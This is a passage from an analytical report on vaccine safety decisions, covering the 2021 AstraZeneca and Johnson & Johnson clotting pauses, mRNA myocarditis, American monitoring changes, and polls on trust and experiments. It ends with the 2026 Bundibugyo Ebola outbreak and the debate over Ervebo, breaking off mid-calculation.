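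*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial run of MaxSPRT, a statistical test designed for repeated checks as data accumulate, on the records of about eight million insured Americans. The test detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs expected to be harmless. But it accounts only for chance, so if vaccinated people are sicker to begin with, more checks will make the wrong answer look more certain. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that these tests also assume old data stay the same, although hospitals and insurers often correct their records later.

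### Blood clots after two vaccines

Britain gave the first doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine outside a trial on 4 January 2021. On 7 March, Austria stopped using one batch after a nurse died. Denmark paused the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March, ten weeks after the first dose. By then about 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received it. Most were in Britain, which had started with its oldest residents, who rarely develop the clotting syndrome that prompted these pauses. Germany had at first restricted the vaccine to people under 65, which probably helped its doctors notice the syndrome.

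The patients had an unusual combination of clots and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that form clots. Most of those tested had antibodies that activate platelets. On 18 March, the European Medicines Agency concluded in *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks despite a possible link to these clots, and several countries resumed vaccination the next day.

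Early estimates of the risk were unreliable. In April, according to Medical Xpress (2021), experts put it at four to six cases per million doses, and about 25% of patients had died. By late June, ATAGI's *Weighing up the potential benefits against risk of harm* (2021), a guide from the Australian government's vaccine advisers, gave about 20 cases per million first doses, and 3% of Australian patients had died. Doctors had learned to look for the syndrome, so they were finding milder cases and treating them sooner. Estimated deaths changed less, from about 1.3 per million doses to 0.6. The European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 vaccine safety update VAXZEVRIA* (2021) also removed a statement that most cases were in women under 60, because the imbalance had turned out smaller than it first seemed.

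Johnson & Johnson's vaccine uses similar technology and causes the same syndrome. American clinics began giving it in early March 2021. On 13 April, officials recommended a pause after six cases among 6.8 million recipients. Knowing from Europe what to look for helped them find the problem in about six weeks. They lifted the pause after ten days, when there were 15 confirmed cases, and added a warning instead of an age limit. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another one.

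### Why countries set different age limits

The risk of clots was the same wherever people received the vaccine, but the benefit depended on how much virus was circulating. The Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), from a risk communication group at Cambridge, compared the two in April. The table shows both per 100,000 people vaccinated. The benefit is the number of intensive care admissions prevented over 16 weeks at three levels of infection, assuming the vaccine is 80% effective.

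| Age | Clots from the vaccine | Admissions prevented: 2 in 10,000 infected | 6 in 10,000 infected | 20 in 10,000 infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

Britain was at the lowest of these levels in March, and on 7 April its advisers recommended a different vaccine for people under 30. By the end of April, infections had fallen to about 0.6 in 10,000. At that level, the vaccine would prevent 0.8 admissions per 100,000 people in their thirties, no more than the number of clots it was expected to cause. Newer data had also raised the estimate of clots. On 7 May, the advisers extended this advice to people under 40.

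The European Medicines Agency set no age limit. The Week's *The AstraZeneca blood clot risk in context* reports that people in the rest of Europe were more likely to catch the virus than people in Britain. The agency's *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use* (2021) left the decision to national governments, and its *Annex to Vaxzevria Art.5.3* (2021) provided charts for monthly infection rates of 55, 401 and 886 per 100,000 so that each government could use the chart for the rate closest to its own.

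France nevertheless limited the vaccine to people aged 55 and over, and Germany mainly to those over 60. The table alone does not justify these limits, since people in their fifties gain far more than they risk even at the lowest level of infection. But the table leaves out the availability of other vaccines, which Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) says people should also weigh. At the middle level of infection, a person aged 20 to 29 could wait eight weeks for a vaccine without the clotting risk before the danger from COVID-19 outweighed the danger they had avoided. A person in their fifties could wait less than two days. Age limits that excluded people in their fifties therefore made sense only if nobody had to wait, for example if younger people received Pfizer doses that would otherwise have gone to older people. Denmark, with few infections and most of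 its oldest residents already vaccinated, dropped AstraZeneca's vaccine in April and accepted a delay of some weeks.

In Australia the virus was rarer still. ATAGI estimated that at the infection rate of the country's first wave, vaccinating 100,000 people in their fifties would cause 2.7 cases of the clotting syndrome and prevent 1.4 intensive care admissions and 0.1 deaths. At Europe's infection rate in January 2021, it would prevent 28 admissions and 14 deaths. ATAGI preferred Pfizer's vaccine for everyone under 60, though it warned that infections could rise at any time. They were already rising in Sydney, and within four weeks ATAGI was urging all adults there to take whichever vaccine they could get. By then, people who had waited for Pfizer were unprotected in a growing outbreak. A calculation based on the current infection rate undervalues a vaccine that protects for months, because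 the clotting risk comes only once while the benefit keeps growing.

### What a pause costs

A pause leaves people unprotected for longer. At the middle level of infection in the table, delaying vaccination by a week leads to about 2.6 extra intensive care admissions per 100,000 people in their sixties. It prevents at most 0.2 clots, and only if those people later get a different vaccine, because giving them the same one would just delay the clots. For people in their twenties, a week's pause leads to about 0.14 extra admissions and could prevent up to 1.1 clots. The case for a pause is therefore much stronger for younger people.

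The main argument for pausing is that officials do not know at first how many cases they are missing. As with a trial, learning this matters only if it could change the decision. Suppose German doctors had reported only one in ten of the brain-vein clots. The true rate would then have been about 4.4 per 100,000, still far below the 41 admissions prevented among people in their sixties. No plausible level of underreporting would have justified withholding the vaccine from them if no other was available. Underreporting could have justified withholding it from people in their twenties, among whom it prevented 2.2 admissions.

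A pause can also save patients by alerting doctors. Doctors commonly treat clots with heparin, which was thought to make this syndrome worse, and some of the first American patients had received it. Officials could have sent the same warning without stopping vaccination, though fewer doctors might have noticed. The American pause also disrupted vaccination little, because Johnson & Johnson's vaccine made up less than 4% of the doses given and the country had plenty of other vaccines.

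A commentator in UnHerd (2021) had called the European pauses "stupid and harmful" and still believed in April that they had caused more deaths than they prevented. But after seeing the clotting data, he accepted that the balance of risks and benefits was close for people under 30. The data support pausing vaccination for younger adults while continuing it for older ones. Most European governments first paused it for all ages and set age limits later. Pauses can also affect confidence in vaccines, which the next section covers.

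### Heart inflammation after mRNA vaccines

In the first half of 2021, doctors in Israel and the United States noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men who had received mRNA vaccines. *SARS-CoV-2 Related Myocarditis* gives a rate of about 106 cases per million for boys in their mid to late teens, the group at highest risk. At that rate, we would expect only about one case in a trial with 10,000 vaccinated teenage boys.

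*Rare Heterogeneous Adverse Events Associated with mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccines* reports 136 definite or probable cases of myocarditis after second doses among about 5.1 million people in Israel. Males aged 16 to 19 had 13.6 times as many cases as expected. The American figures below come from reports to VAERS up to June 2021, and the European figures come from linked national records summarised in *Myocarditis associated with COVID-19 vaccination*.

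| Group, after the second dose | Cases per million |
|---|---|
| American men under 30, either mRNA vaccine | 40 |
| American women under 30, either mRNA vaccine | 4.2 |
| American men aged 30 and over, either mRNA vaccine | 2.4 |
| American women aged 30 and over, either mRNA vaccine | 1.0 |
| People under 30, Pfizer (excess cases) | 26 in France, 57 in Nordic countries |
| People under 30, Moderna (excess cases) | 130 in France, 190 in Nordic countries |

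Most patients recovered quickly. Because the risk differed greatly between the two vaccines, officials could reduce it without pausing vaccination. According to the French figures, giving young people Pfizer's vaccine instead of Moderna's would prevent four-fifths of the excess cases. In autumn 2021, several European countries, including Sweden, Finland, France and Germany, stopped or advised against using Moderna's vaccine in young people or young men. Pfizer's was plentiful by then, so the change had few drawbacks. The United States continued to offer both.

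Both COVID-19 and the vaccines against it can cause myocarditis. *Immunomodulating Therapies in Acute Myocarditis and Recurrent/Acute Pericarditis* gives about 3 cases per 100,000 vaccinated people and 11 per 100,000 infected people. Comparing these rates directly overstates the benefit of vaccination, because not everyone who is unvaccinated catches the virus. Even if the vaccine prevented every infection, it would reduce myocarditis only among people whose chance of infection without it was above 27% (3 ÷ 11). Most unvaccinated people probably faced a higher chance than that by the end of 2021. The comparison is less favourable for young men, because their risk from the vaccine was several times the average. The case for vaccinating them depended more on the other harms of COVID-19 and on protecting people around them.

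### Monitoring since 2025

Changes to American monitoring could make safety signals harder to interpret. On 8 October 2026, HHS (2026) announced a programme on vaccine injuries. CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* lists its four parts: a clinic for people with health problems after vaccination, a proposal to pay doctors for filing VAERS reports, a requirement that electronic health records capture such problems, and a contract to modernise VAERS.

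Scott welcomes easier reporting but objects that neither the payments nor the clinic involves checking whether a vaccine caused the illness. Suppose doctors now report one in ten of the illnesses that follow vaccination by coincidence, and payment raises this to one in two. Reports of these illnesses would increase fivefold with no change in the vaccine's safety. Fuller reporting could still help researchers detect a new syndrome if they follow it up with controlled comparisons. The vaccine safety researcher Daniel Salmon, quoted in History of Vaccines' *Vaccine Injuries Are Real, Rare, and Dwarfed by the Diseases They Prevent* (2026), also supports more research but says it "needs to be rigorous science."

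Other American data have become scarcer. A January 2026 study, summarised by Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, found that 38 of 82 CDC databases once updated at least monthly had stopped being updated without explanation. Of those 38, 33 covered vaccination. According to AJMC (2026), most of the pauses began in March and April 2025, when many CDC staff were leaving, and only one of the 38 had resumed by December. Researchers cannot calculate rates from adverse event reports without current figures on how many people have been vaccinated.

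Other countries can fill part of the gap. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, published in April 2026, describes monthly MaxSPRT checks that compare illness after vaccination with background rates. The study was retrospective, so it shows that such checks are feasible but not that they would have changed decisions at the time.

### Rolling out quickly while still learning

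Most countries gave COVID-19 vaccines to the oldest people first. This prevented the most deaths per dose, but it delayed the discovery of harms that mainly affect the young. Many health workers are under 50 and receive vaccines early anyway, so officials who follow them closely from the first day can learn about risks to younger adults before offering large numbers of them the vaccine. At ATAGI's rate of 20 per million, 200,000 younger health workers would be expected to have four cases of the clotting syndrome, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

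Randomising the order of invitations would reveal more about a vaccine's safety than comparing reports of illness with background rates. Suppose two million people in the same age group are waiting and clinics need eight weeks to reach them all. Officials could choose by lottery which million to vaccinate first. If one person in 1,000 has an ordinary blood clot each year, about 77 people in the later group would have one in four weeks. If the vaccine raised the risk by 50%, about 115 people in the earlier group would have one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A comparison with background rates could easily miss that increase, because estimates of those rates are often wrong by more than 50%. The lottery would also allow officials to measure the vaccine's benefit, but the comparison ends when clinics vaccinate the second group, so it cannot detect late harms.

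Officials can also decide before a rollout what would make them pause it. They could commit to pausing vaccination in any age group where estimated serious harms exceed the severe illnesses prevented at the current level of infection, and specify what evidence would restart it. Such a rule would have spared older people the general pause in March 2021. But officials would still need some discretion, because nobody can set a precise threshold for a syndrome that doctors have not yet described.

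However well monitoring works, some people will be injured before anyone detects the harm. Britain's vaccine compensation scheme offers £120,000, but only to people assessed as at least 60% disabled. *Rollout of Covid vaccines extraordinary feat* reports that about 1% of more than 20,000 COVID-related claims had led to payment. According to Morning Star (2026), Hallett recommended raising the maximum payment to at least £200,000 and abolishing the 60% threshold. Ministers promised in October 2026 to reform the scheme, according to Cedar News' *Covid vaccine compensation scheme set for overhaul after Inquiry criticism* (2026). If one vaccine recipient in 50,000 were seriously injured, paying each injured person £200,000 would cost £4 per person vaccinated.

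US injury claims over COVID-19 vaccines do not go to the federal court that handles most vaccine injury claims, as CBS News' *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation court* explains. AMGA (2026) reported in July that HHS was moving to create an injury table for these vaccines. Such tables list conditions that officials presume a vaccine caused if symptoms begin within a set time after vaccination.

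A presumption of this kind helps because evidence about a group rarely shows what caused one person's injury. When Germany had seven brain-vein clots where one was expected, about six of the seven were probably due to the vaccine, so each patient had a strong claim. If a vaccine raised the rate of ordinary clots by 5%, it would have caused about one in 21 of the clots among recipients, and nobody could tell which ones. A compensation scheme would then have to pay many people whom the vaccine did not injure or refuse some whom it did.

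## Public reactions to speed, pauses and experiments

Both sides of the argument over acting early appeal to public trust. Krause and Gruber defended the FDA's two-month rule partly by arguing that people would not trust a vaccine approved on weaker criteria. Critics of the 2021 vaccine pauses argued that visible caution would frighten people away from vaccines that were mostly safe. Both arguments are predictions about how people will behave, but most of the research measures only what people say in polls.

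### Fear of a rushed vaccine

Pew Research Center (2020) surveyed 10,093 American adults in September 2020. 78% were more concerned that a COVID-19 vaccine would be approved too fast, before its safety and effectiveness were fully established, while 20% were more concerned that approval would move too slowly and cause unnecessary delays. Pew did not mention in the question that people might die during a delay.

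The share of Americans who said they would definitely or probably get vaccinated fell from 72% in May to 51% in September. According to The Hill's *Fewer Americans say they would take a COVID-19 vaccine*, it fell nearly 20 points among both Republicans and Democrats, and the share who would "definitely" get the vaccine fell from 42% to 21%.

The partisan gap in worries about political influence on vaccine approval seemed to depend on the question. In a September Kaiser Family Foundation poll, reported by the Miami Herald, 85% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans worried that White House pressure would lead to approval of an unsafe or ineffective vaccine. In an August poll of 2,067 adults that asked about politics in general, 82% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans were worried, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *78% of Americans think vaccine approval process is too politics-driven*.

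By early December, 60% of Americans told Pew they would get vaccinated (YubaNet, 2020). Between the two surveys, the FDA had published its two-month rule, two companies had announced efficacy of about 95%, and President Trump had lost the election. Any of these could have reassured people, so the polls cannot show whether the rule did.

In August 2021, 73% of US adults told Pew they had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, far more than had said in September 2020 that they would get one. By then, many people had seen friends and relatives vaccinated safely, and some employers had begun to require vaccination. People did worry in 2020 that the vaccine was being rushed, but that worry poorly predicted how many would refuse it.

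### Emergency authorisation or full approval

Survey experiments can separate the effect of an emergency authorisation from the effects of other news. In July 2020, Kreps, Prasad and colleagues showed 1,971 American adults five pairs of imaginary vaccines (*Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, 2020). The researchers randomly varied seven features of each vaccine and asked people which of each pair they would choose, if either, and how likely they would be to take each one.

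| Change in the vaccine | Chance of choosing it | Share willing to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency authorisation instead of full approval | −3 points | −2 points |
| 90% efficacy instead of 50% | +16 points | +9 points |
| Severe side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 points | +4 points |
| Recommended by the CDC instead of President Trump | +9 points | +7 points |
| Made in China instead of the United States | −13 points | −10 points |

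If real behaviour matched these answers, full approval would have persuaded about five million more American adults to take a vaccine. But Pfizer's vaccine received full approval eight months after its emergency authorisation, and waiting until then would have left everyone unvaccinated through a deadly winter. The experiment probably understates the public's dislike of emergency use, because it told people each vaccine's efficacy and risks. Outside the experiment, people may take an emergency authorisation as a sign that nobody knows a vaccine's efficacy and risks yet.

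In June 2021, the Kaiser Family Foundation found that 31% of unvaccinated adults said full approval would make them more likely to get vaccinated. After the FDA approved Pfizer's vaccine that August, daily first doses rose briefly, then fell below their earlier level within weeks. Full approval probably had more effect indirectly, by making it easier for employers and the armed forces to require vaccination.

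People who accept the speed of an authorisation are more likely to want the vaccine. *Perceptions of the safety, development, and approval process* describes a survey of 645 insured people in central Texas. Of those who thought the time taken to authorise COVID-19 vaccines was appropriate, 93% planned to get one, compared with 68% of those who were neutral. People who already trust vaccines are more likely to approve of how regulators handle them, so this does not show that a slower process would have persuaded the others.

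### Support for faster trials

In *Broad cross-national public support for accelerated COVID-19 vaccine trial designs*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2021) surveyed 5,920 people in May 2020 in Australia, Britain, Canada, Hong Kong, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Half compared a standard trial with a human challenge trial. The other half compared separate phase 2 and phase 3 trials with a single combined trial, which would give the vaccine to more people before early safety results were available.

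Three-quarters of respondents preferred the challenge trial to the standard one, and 63% preferred the combined trial to separate phases. Support was similar across countries, age groups and ethnic groups. Respondents rated the challenge trial as slightly more ethical than the standard trial (72% against 68%) and said they would be slightly more likely to take a vaccine tested that way. They rated the combined trial slightly lower than separate phases on both questions.

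Later surveys also found majority support for challenge trials. In *Public attitudes to a human challenge study with SARS-CoV-2*, 69% of British respondents agreed that such a study should take place in their country. *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies* reports that 70% of Singaporeans who had taken part in research found these studies acceptable, compared with 57% of those who had not.

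These results weaken the claim that challenge trials would destroy trust in vaccines, but do not refute it. Broockman and colleagues told every respondent that the faster design would save between two and six months and that a death in the challenge trial was very unlikely. They did not ask how people would react if a volunteer died, and they warn against treating answers about uptake as a forecast. Britain's challenge study tested no vaccine, so nobody has seen whether people would refuse a COVID-19 vaccine tested that way.

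Support also hardly depended on how many months the faster design would save. Some people may have preferred challenge trials for other reasons, such as giving an experimental vaccine to fewer volunteers. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how much the public values speed.

The polls from May and September 2020 can both be right, because people can support quicker ways of testing a vaccine and still fear approving one before testing has established that it is safe. Broockman and colleagues asked about quicker testing, while Pew asked about early approval.

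### What the 2021 pauses did to confidence

Many European countries stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine for about a week in March 2021 while regulators investigated rare blood clots. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared how much vaccination rose before and after the pause, up to early May, in 19 countries that paused the vaccine and nine that did not. If the pause discouraged people from getting vaccinated, vaccination should have grown more slowly afterwards in the countries that paused.

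Jain and Lorgelly estimated that, in the countries that paused, the share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.5 percentage points lower than expected, and the share with two doses was 1.5 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise because there were so few countries. The results are compatible with anything from a six-point fall in first doses to a five-point rise.

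Even a large loss of confidence might not have shown up in these data. Europe was short of vaccine that spring, so when one person refused a dose, someone else was usually waiting for it. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for supply, but this adjustment cannot account for people who would have refused a dose but had not yet been offered one. They acknowledge that people in the other nine countries had also heard about the pauses. They also excluded Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine. More than three-quarters of Danes had nevertheless received two doses of some COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021, a higher share than in the EU as a whole.

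Surveys show larger shifts in opinion over the short term. Jain and Lorgelly cite a YouGov poll of about 8,000 Europeans, taken between 12 and 18 March, in which more people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain considered AstraZeneca's vaccine unsafe than safe. That had not been the case before. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) reports on a survey of people in and around Luxembourg. Their willingness to be vaccinated was falling sharply until the European Medicines Agency declared the vaccine safe on 18 March. People who answered just after the announcement were substantially more willing than those who answered just before.

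Albanese and colleagues' result suggests that the damage was quickly reversible, but it cannot show whether the pause or the news of the clots caused it. The damage also did not appear everywhere. In *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public’s vaccination intentions*, de Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022) report no significant changes between two rounds of a survey of 2,628 Dutch people, one shortly before the suspension and one shortly after it ended. Some people may have switched vaccines rather than refused vaccination. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites research showing that the suspension shifted Italians towards Pfizer's vaccine, especially in regions where people searched online more often for side effects.

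In the United States, daily vaccine doses peaked at about 3.4 million in mid-April 2021, just as officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Most of the keenest people had been vaccinated by then, and supply was overtaking demand, but some critics blamed the pause for the decline.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, used online surveys of 56,193 unvaccinated Americans to track opinion day by day. They counted as hesitant anyone who planned to refuse or delay vaccination. The hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off.

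Part of that rise occurred because willing people got vaccinated and left the unvaccinated group, so those who remained were more hesitant on average even if nobody changed their mind. A better measure is the hesitant share of all respondents. Multiplying Salmon and colleagues' figures by the share of respondents who were unvaccinated gives about 42% before the pause, 43% during it and 40% afterwards.

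Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, however, hesitancy had been falling before the pause, rose during it and then levelled off. Only 5% to 7% of the people who saw the survey invitations took part, so the sample may not represent the country. Still, the results make a large nationwide loss of confidence unlikely, at least over the following three weeks.

### Lasting damage

A dengue vaccine provides some of the clearest evidence that trust can collapse. The Philippines began giving Dengvaxia to schoolchildren in April 2016. More than 800,000 had received it by November 2017, when the manufacturer announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. In surveys by Heidi Larson and colleagues, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018.

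The Dengvaxia case supports the fear that a harm discovered after mass use can damage confidence in other vaccines too. It is weaker evidence against speed itself, because Dengvaxia had already been through large trials, and the bitter political scandal that followed the announcement may also have reduced confidence.

Evidence about pauses is much more limited. Salmon and colleagues suggest that investigating safety problems openly may protect confidence, but their surveys ended less than three weeks after the American pause. Albanese and colleagues followed opinion for about a month. These studies can't show whether a pause makes people more or less willing to take a different vaccine years later. Officials are therefore guessing when they pause a vaccine, or keep using it, to protect trust.

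### Objections to experiments

Trials can also provoke distrust, even when they compare two things that people would accept separately. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Some participants read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, and others read that the director put up posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to one of the two methods to find out which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.9, the posters 4.4 and the experiment 2.7.

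Meyer and colleagues found a similar pattern with blood pressure drugs and in six areas outside hospitals, but not with proposals for a basic income. One explanation is that people think experts should already know what works. Another is that people object to the lack of consent. In the four studies where Meyer and colleagues analysed comments, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or informed those affected, while fewer than 1% made this complaint about a policy imposed on everyone.

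Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that people object to an experiment if they object to either of the options it assigns. Suppose 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of people, but an experiment that assigns the two desserts at random is unacceptable to 60%. The experiment should therefore be compared with the option each person likes less. When they estimated this comparison for seven of the nine scenarios, the difference disappeared. They thought the two medical scenarios had other flaws. In the hospital scenario, only the experiment made it obvious that some patients would go without an available safeguard. In the blood pressure scenario, only the experiment involved a doctor who was unsure how to treat patients and might be running a trial illegally.

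Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asked 1,955 people to rate two policies together with an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. Although 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, 37% ranked the experiment best of the three options.

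In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar and two colleagues (2023) challenged the finding again. They reproduced the original result when they repeated the study directly, but did not find it consistently in six variations. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the variations changed too many things at once to show why the result had disappeared. Some people seem to object to experiments as such, but how many depends heavily on what the experiment tests and how researchers describe it.

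Vogt, Heck and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for an emergency in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (2024). Between August 2020 and February 2021, they put similar choices to 2,909 members of the American public and 2,149 clinicians, mostly nurses. People objected most to an experiment comparing two sets of mask rules. The public rated it 0.56 standard deviations below the set of rules they liked less, and clinicians rated it 0.74 below. Neither group rated a trial of two types of COVID-19 vaccine significantly below the vaccine they liked less, and 65% of the public and 58% of clinicians ranked the trial as the best option.

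Clinicians objected to a trial comparing two steroids for COVID-19, but the public did not. The clinicians' objections matter because trials need hospital staff to enrol patients. Enrolment in RECOVERY varied widely between hospitals, though staffing differences could also explain much of that variation.

These findings give governments little reason to assume that the public would reject a vaccine trial in a pandemic. Most people in Vogt and colleagues' study preferred testing two vaccines to choosing one without a test, so Britain could probably have defended a randomised comparison of short and long gaps between vaccine doses. Experiments with masks or school closures may need more explanation. Vogt and colleagues cite a Norwegian trial of school reopening that researchers abandoned for lack of support.

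All of these experiments compared two active options, and none asked people to accept a delay in getting a vaccine against a disease that might kill them. The scenarios did not mention consent. Vogt and colleagues report that objections become less common, but do not disappear, when people know that participants consented. Actual enrolment, as in Liberia's placebo-controlled trial of Ebola vaccines, is better evidence than these ratings. But volunteers do not represent everyone, so enrolment cannot show how others in their community felt about the trial.

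## A vaccine for one Ebola virus used against another: the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak

In May 2026, laboratories confirmed that Bundibugyo virus was causing an outbreak of Ebola-like disease in northeastern DR Congo. The virus had no approved vaccine or drug, but a global stockpile held about 500,000 doses of Ervebo, a vaccine that protects well against the related Ebola virus. By early December, nearly 6,000 people had died and experts were still arguing about whether to use Ervebo against Bundibugyo.

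The Ervebo vaccine is a live virus, originally from livestock, that carries the surface protein of Ebola virus. It trains the immune system to attack that protein, so it can help against Bundibugyo virus only if that virus's surface protein is similar enough. The Congolese virologist Placide Mbala told an emergency meeting that Bundibugyo virus differs genetically from the other known species by more than 30%, according to the French research agency ANRS MIE's record of the meeting, *Emergency Scientific Consultation* (2026).

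### Five months from advice to trial

The health ministry declared the outbreak on 15 May, when it knew of 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths (Wight, Schulz and Banadyga, 2026, *Antibodies Cross-Reactive with Bundibugyo Virus in Ferrets Vaccinated with Ebola Virus Vaccine*). On 28 May, WHO (2026) recommended against using Ervebo in the outbreak except in controlled research. The table gives the main events and the nearest available counts for DR Congo. The first two rows count suspected cases, and the figures for 9 November are estimated from the counts before and after that date.

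| Date in 2026 | Event | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Outbreak declared | 246 | 65 |
| 28 May | WHO advises against Ervebo outside research | about 500 | over 170 |
| 7 August | WHO announces that its experts want a trial of Ervebo | 4,053 | 1,850 |
| 31 August | WHO keeps the research-only rule | over 6,000 | over 3,000 |
| 23 October | First person vaccinated in the Tumaini trial | 9,552 | 4,602 |
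| 9 November | MSF calls for an end to the rule | about 10,800 | about 5,300 |
| 30 November | First Bundibugyo-specific vaccine enters the trial | over 12,100 | nearly 6,000 |

On 31 July, after seeing new animal data, WHO's experts changed their minds about a trial. *WHO calls for Phase III Ervebo vaccine trial amid Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (Beaney, 2026) reports that all but one agreed that Ervebo should go straight into a phase 3 trial. The Congolese government then asked for doses from the stockpile. According to WHO (2026), it received an initial 70,000, with 20,000 for the trial and 50,000 for health and frontline workers.

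On 31 August, WHO (2026) confirmed a rule that was looser than "research only". Peoples Gazette's *WHO restricts Ervebo vaccine use in Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reports that research could include observational studies with no control arm. Doctors could also use Ervebo outside research in exceptional cases if a study was not feasible and they kept reliable records. WHO still recommended vaccinating health workers in areas with a history of Ebola outbreaks, to protect them against Ebola virus itself.

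Teams in the city of Bunia vaccinated the first trial participant in late October, probably on the 23rd. *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026), an announcement by MSF's research arm, Epicentre, is dated the 23rd, but its text gives the 26th. By then about 4,400 people had died since WHO's first advice. Researchers in Uganda, who had prepared in advance, needed only four days to start their Sudan virus trial in 2025.

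Part of the delay came from having no one to run a trial. In June, Filovirus CORC (2026), an international group of researchers who study these viruses, noted that WHO would no longer sponsor the vaccine trial planned for such outbreaks and called finding a replacement sponsor a critical issue. WHO restricted Ervebo to research for five months, and for most of that time there was no efficacy trial to join.

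### Monkeys, ferrets and antibodies

In a 2011 experiment, three of four macaques given the Ervebo vaccine survived infection with Bundibugyo virus, compared with one of four controls. With so few animals, an ineffective vaccine would produce a result at least this good about one time in four.

Mire, Geisbert and colleagues (2013), in *Vesicular Stomatitis Virus-Based Vaccines Protect Nonhuman Primates against Bundibugyo ebolavirus*, tried other combinations in groups of three macaques. When they mixed the Ebola vaccine with a similar one against Sudan virus in one injection, only one of the three animals survived, the same as in the untreated group. All three survived in the group that got the Sudan vaccine first and the Ebola vaccine two weeks later, as did all three given a vaccine made for Bundibugyo virus.

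The mixture's failure is weak evidence against Ervebo, because only half of the mixture was the Ebola vaccine and the groups were too small to distinguish one survivor in three from three in four. The success of the two-step schedule also offers little support for Ervebo, since that schedule required another, unlicensed vaccine.

The clearest animal result came from an unpublished study in ferrets. Every ferret given a research version of Ervebo survived, while all the controls died within ten days, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *WHO Urges Ervebo Vaccine Trial in DR Congo Ebola Outbreak*. That difference is hard to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show how well the licensed vaccine works in people.

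Vaccinated people produce antibodies that recognise Bundibugyo virus, although far fewer than against Ebola virus. Lhomme, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-reactive Bundibugyo antibody responses after licensed Ebola vaccines*, found these antibodies in 179 blood samples from an earlier West African trial, at every age tested. Filovirus CORC put the levels at about a tenth of those against Ebola virus, or lower. A separate study of 1,081 vaccinated people found the antibodies in about half of those in the Congolese city of Beni, but the pattern in Mbandaka was very different.

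Nobody knows what antibody level protects against Bundibugyo virus. A tenth of the level Ervebo produces against Ebola virus might be enough if that level is many times what people need against Ebola, but would do almost nothing if it is only a little more than they need. The animal and antibody results make some protection plausible, but they cannot show how much. WHO's experts thought the vaccine might prevent deaths while doing little to prevent illness or transmission.

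### Deaths among vaccinated patients

Ervebo seems to have had that effect on Ebola virus in the 2018–2020 outbreak. Coulborn and colleagues reported in 2024 that 25% of vaccinated patients in treatment centres died, compared with 56% of unvaccinated patients. If the vaccine caused the whole difference, it more than halved the risk of death among people who fell ill despite vaccination.

But these patients were not randomised. The death rate was lower even among people vaccinated only a few days before their first symptoms, who would have had few antibodies by then. The vaccine may trigger an early immune reaction that helps, or vaccinated people may have reached treatment sooner because teams were already monitoring them as contacts. The study was also of the virus that Ervebo targets, so halving the death rate is an optimistic guess for Bundibugyo virus.

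In July, Kuppalli, Lokudu and colleagues (2026) reported the first data on vaccinated people with Bundibugyo virus disease in *Reconsidering the rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP vaccine during the 2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak*, a comment in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*. Of the more than 1,000 patients with confirmed infections by 24 June, nine had received Ervebo in earlier campaigns, and all nine survived. Vaccination status was on record for 242 of the people who had died, and none of them had been vaccinated.

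If the vaccine gave no protection, the chance of all nine surviving would be (1 − death rate)⁹. The answer depends heavily on the death rate used:

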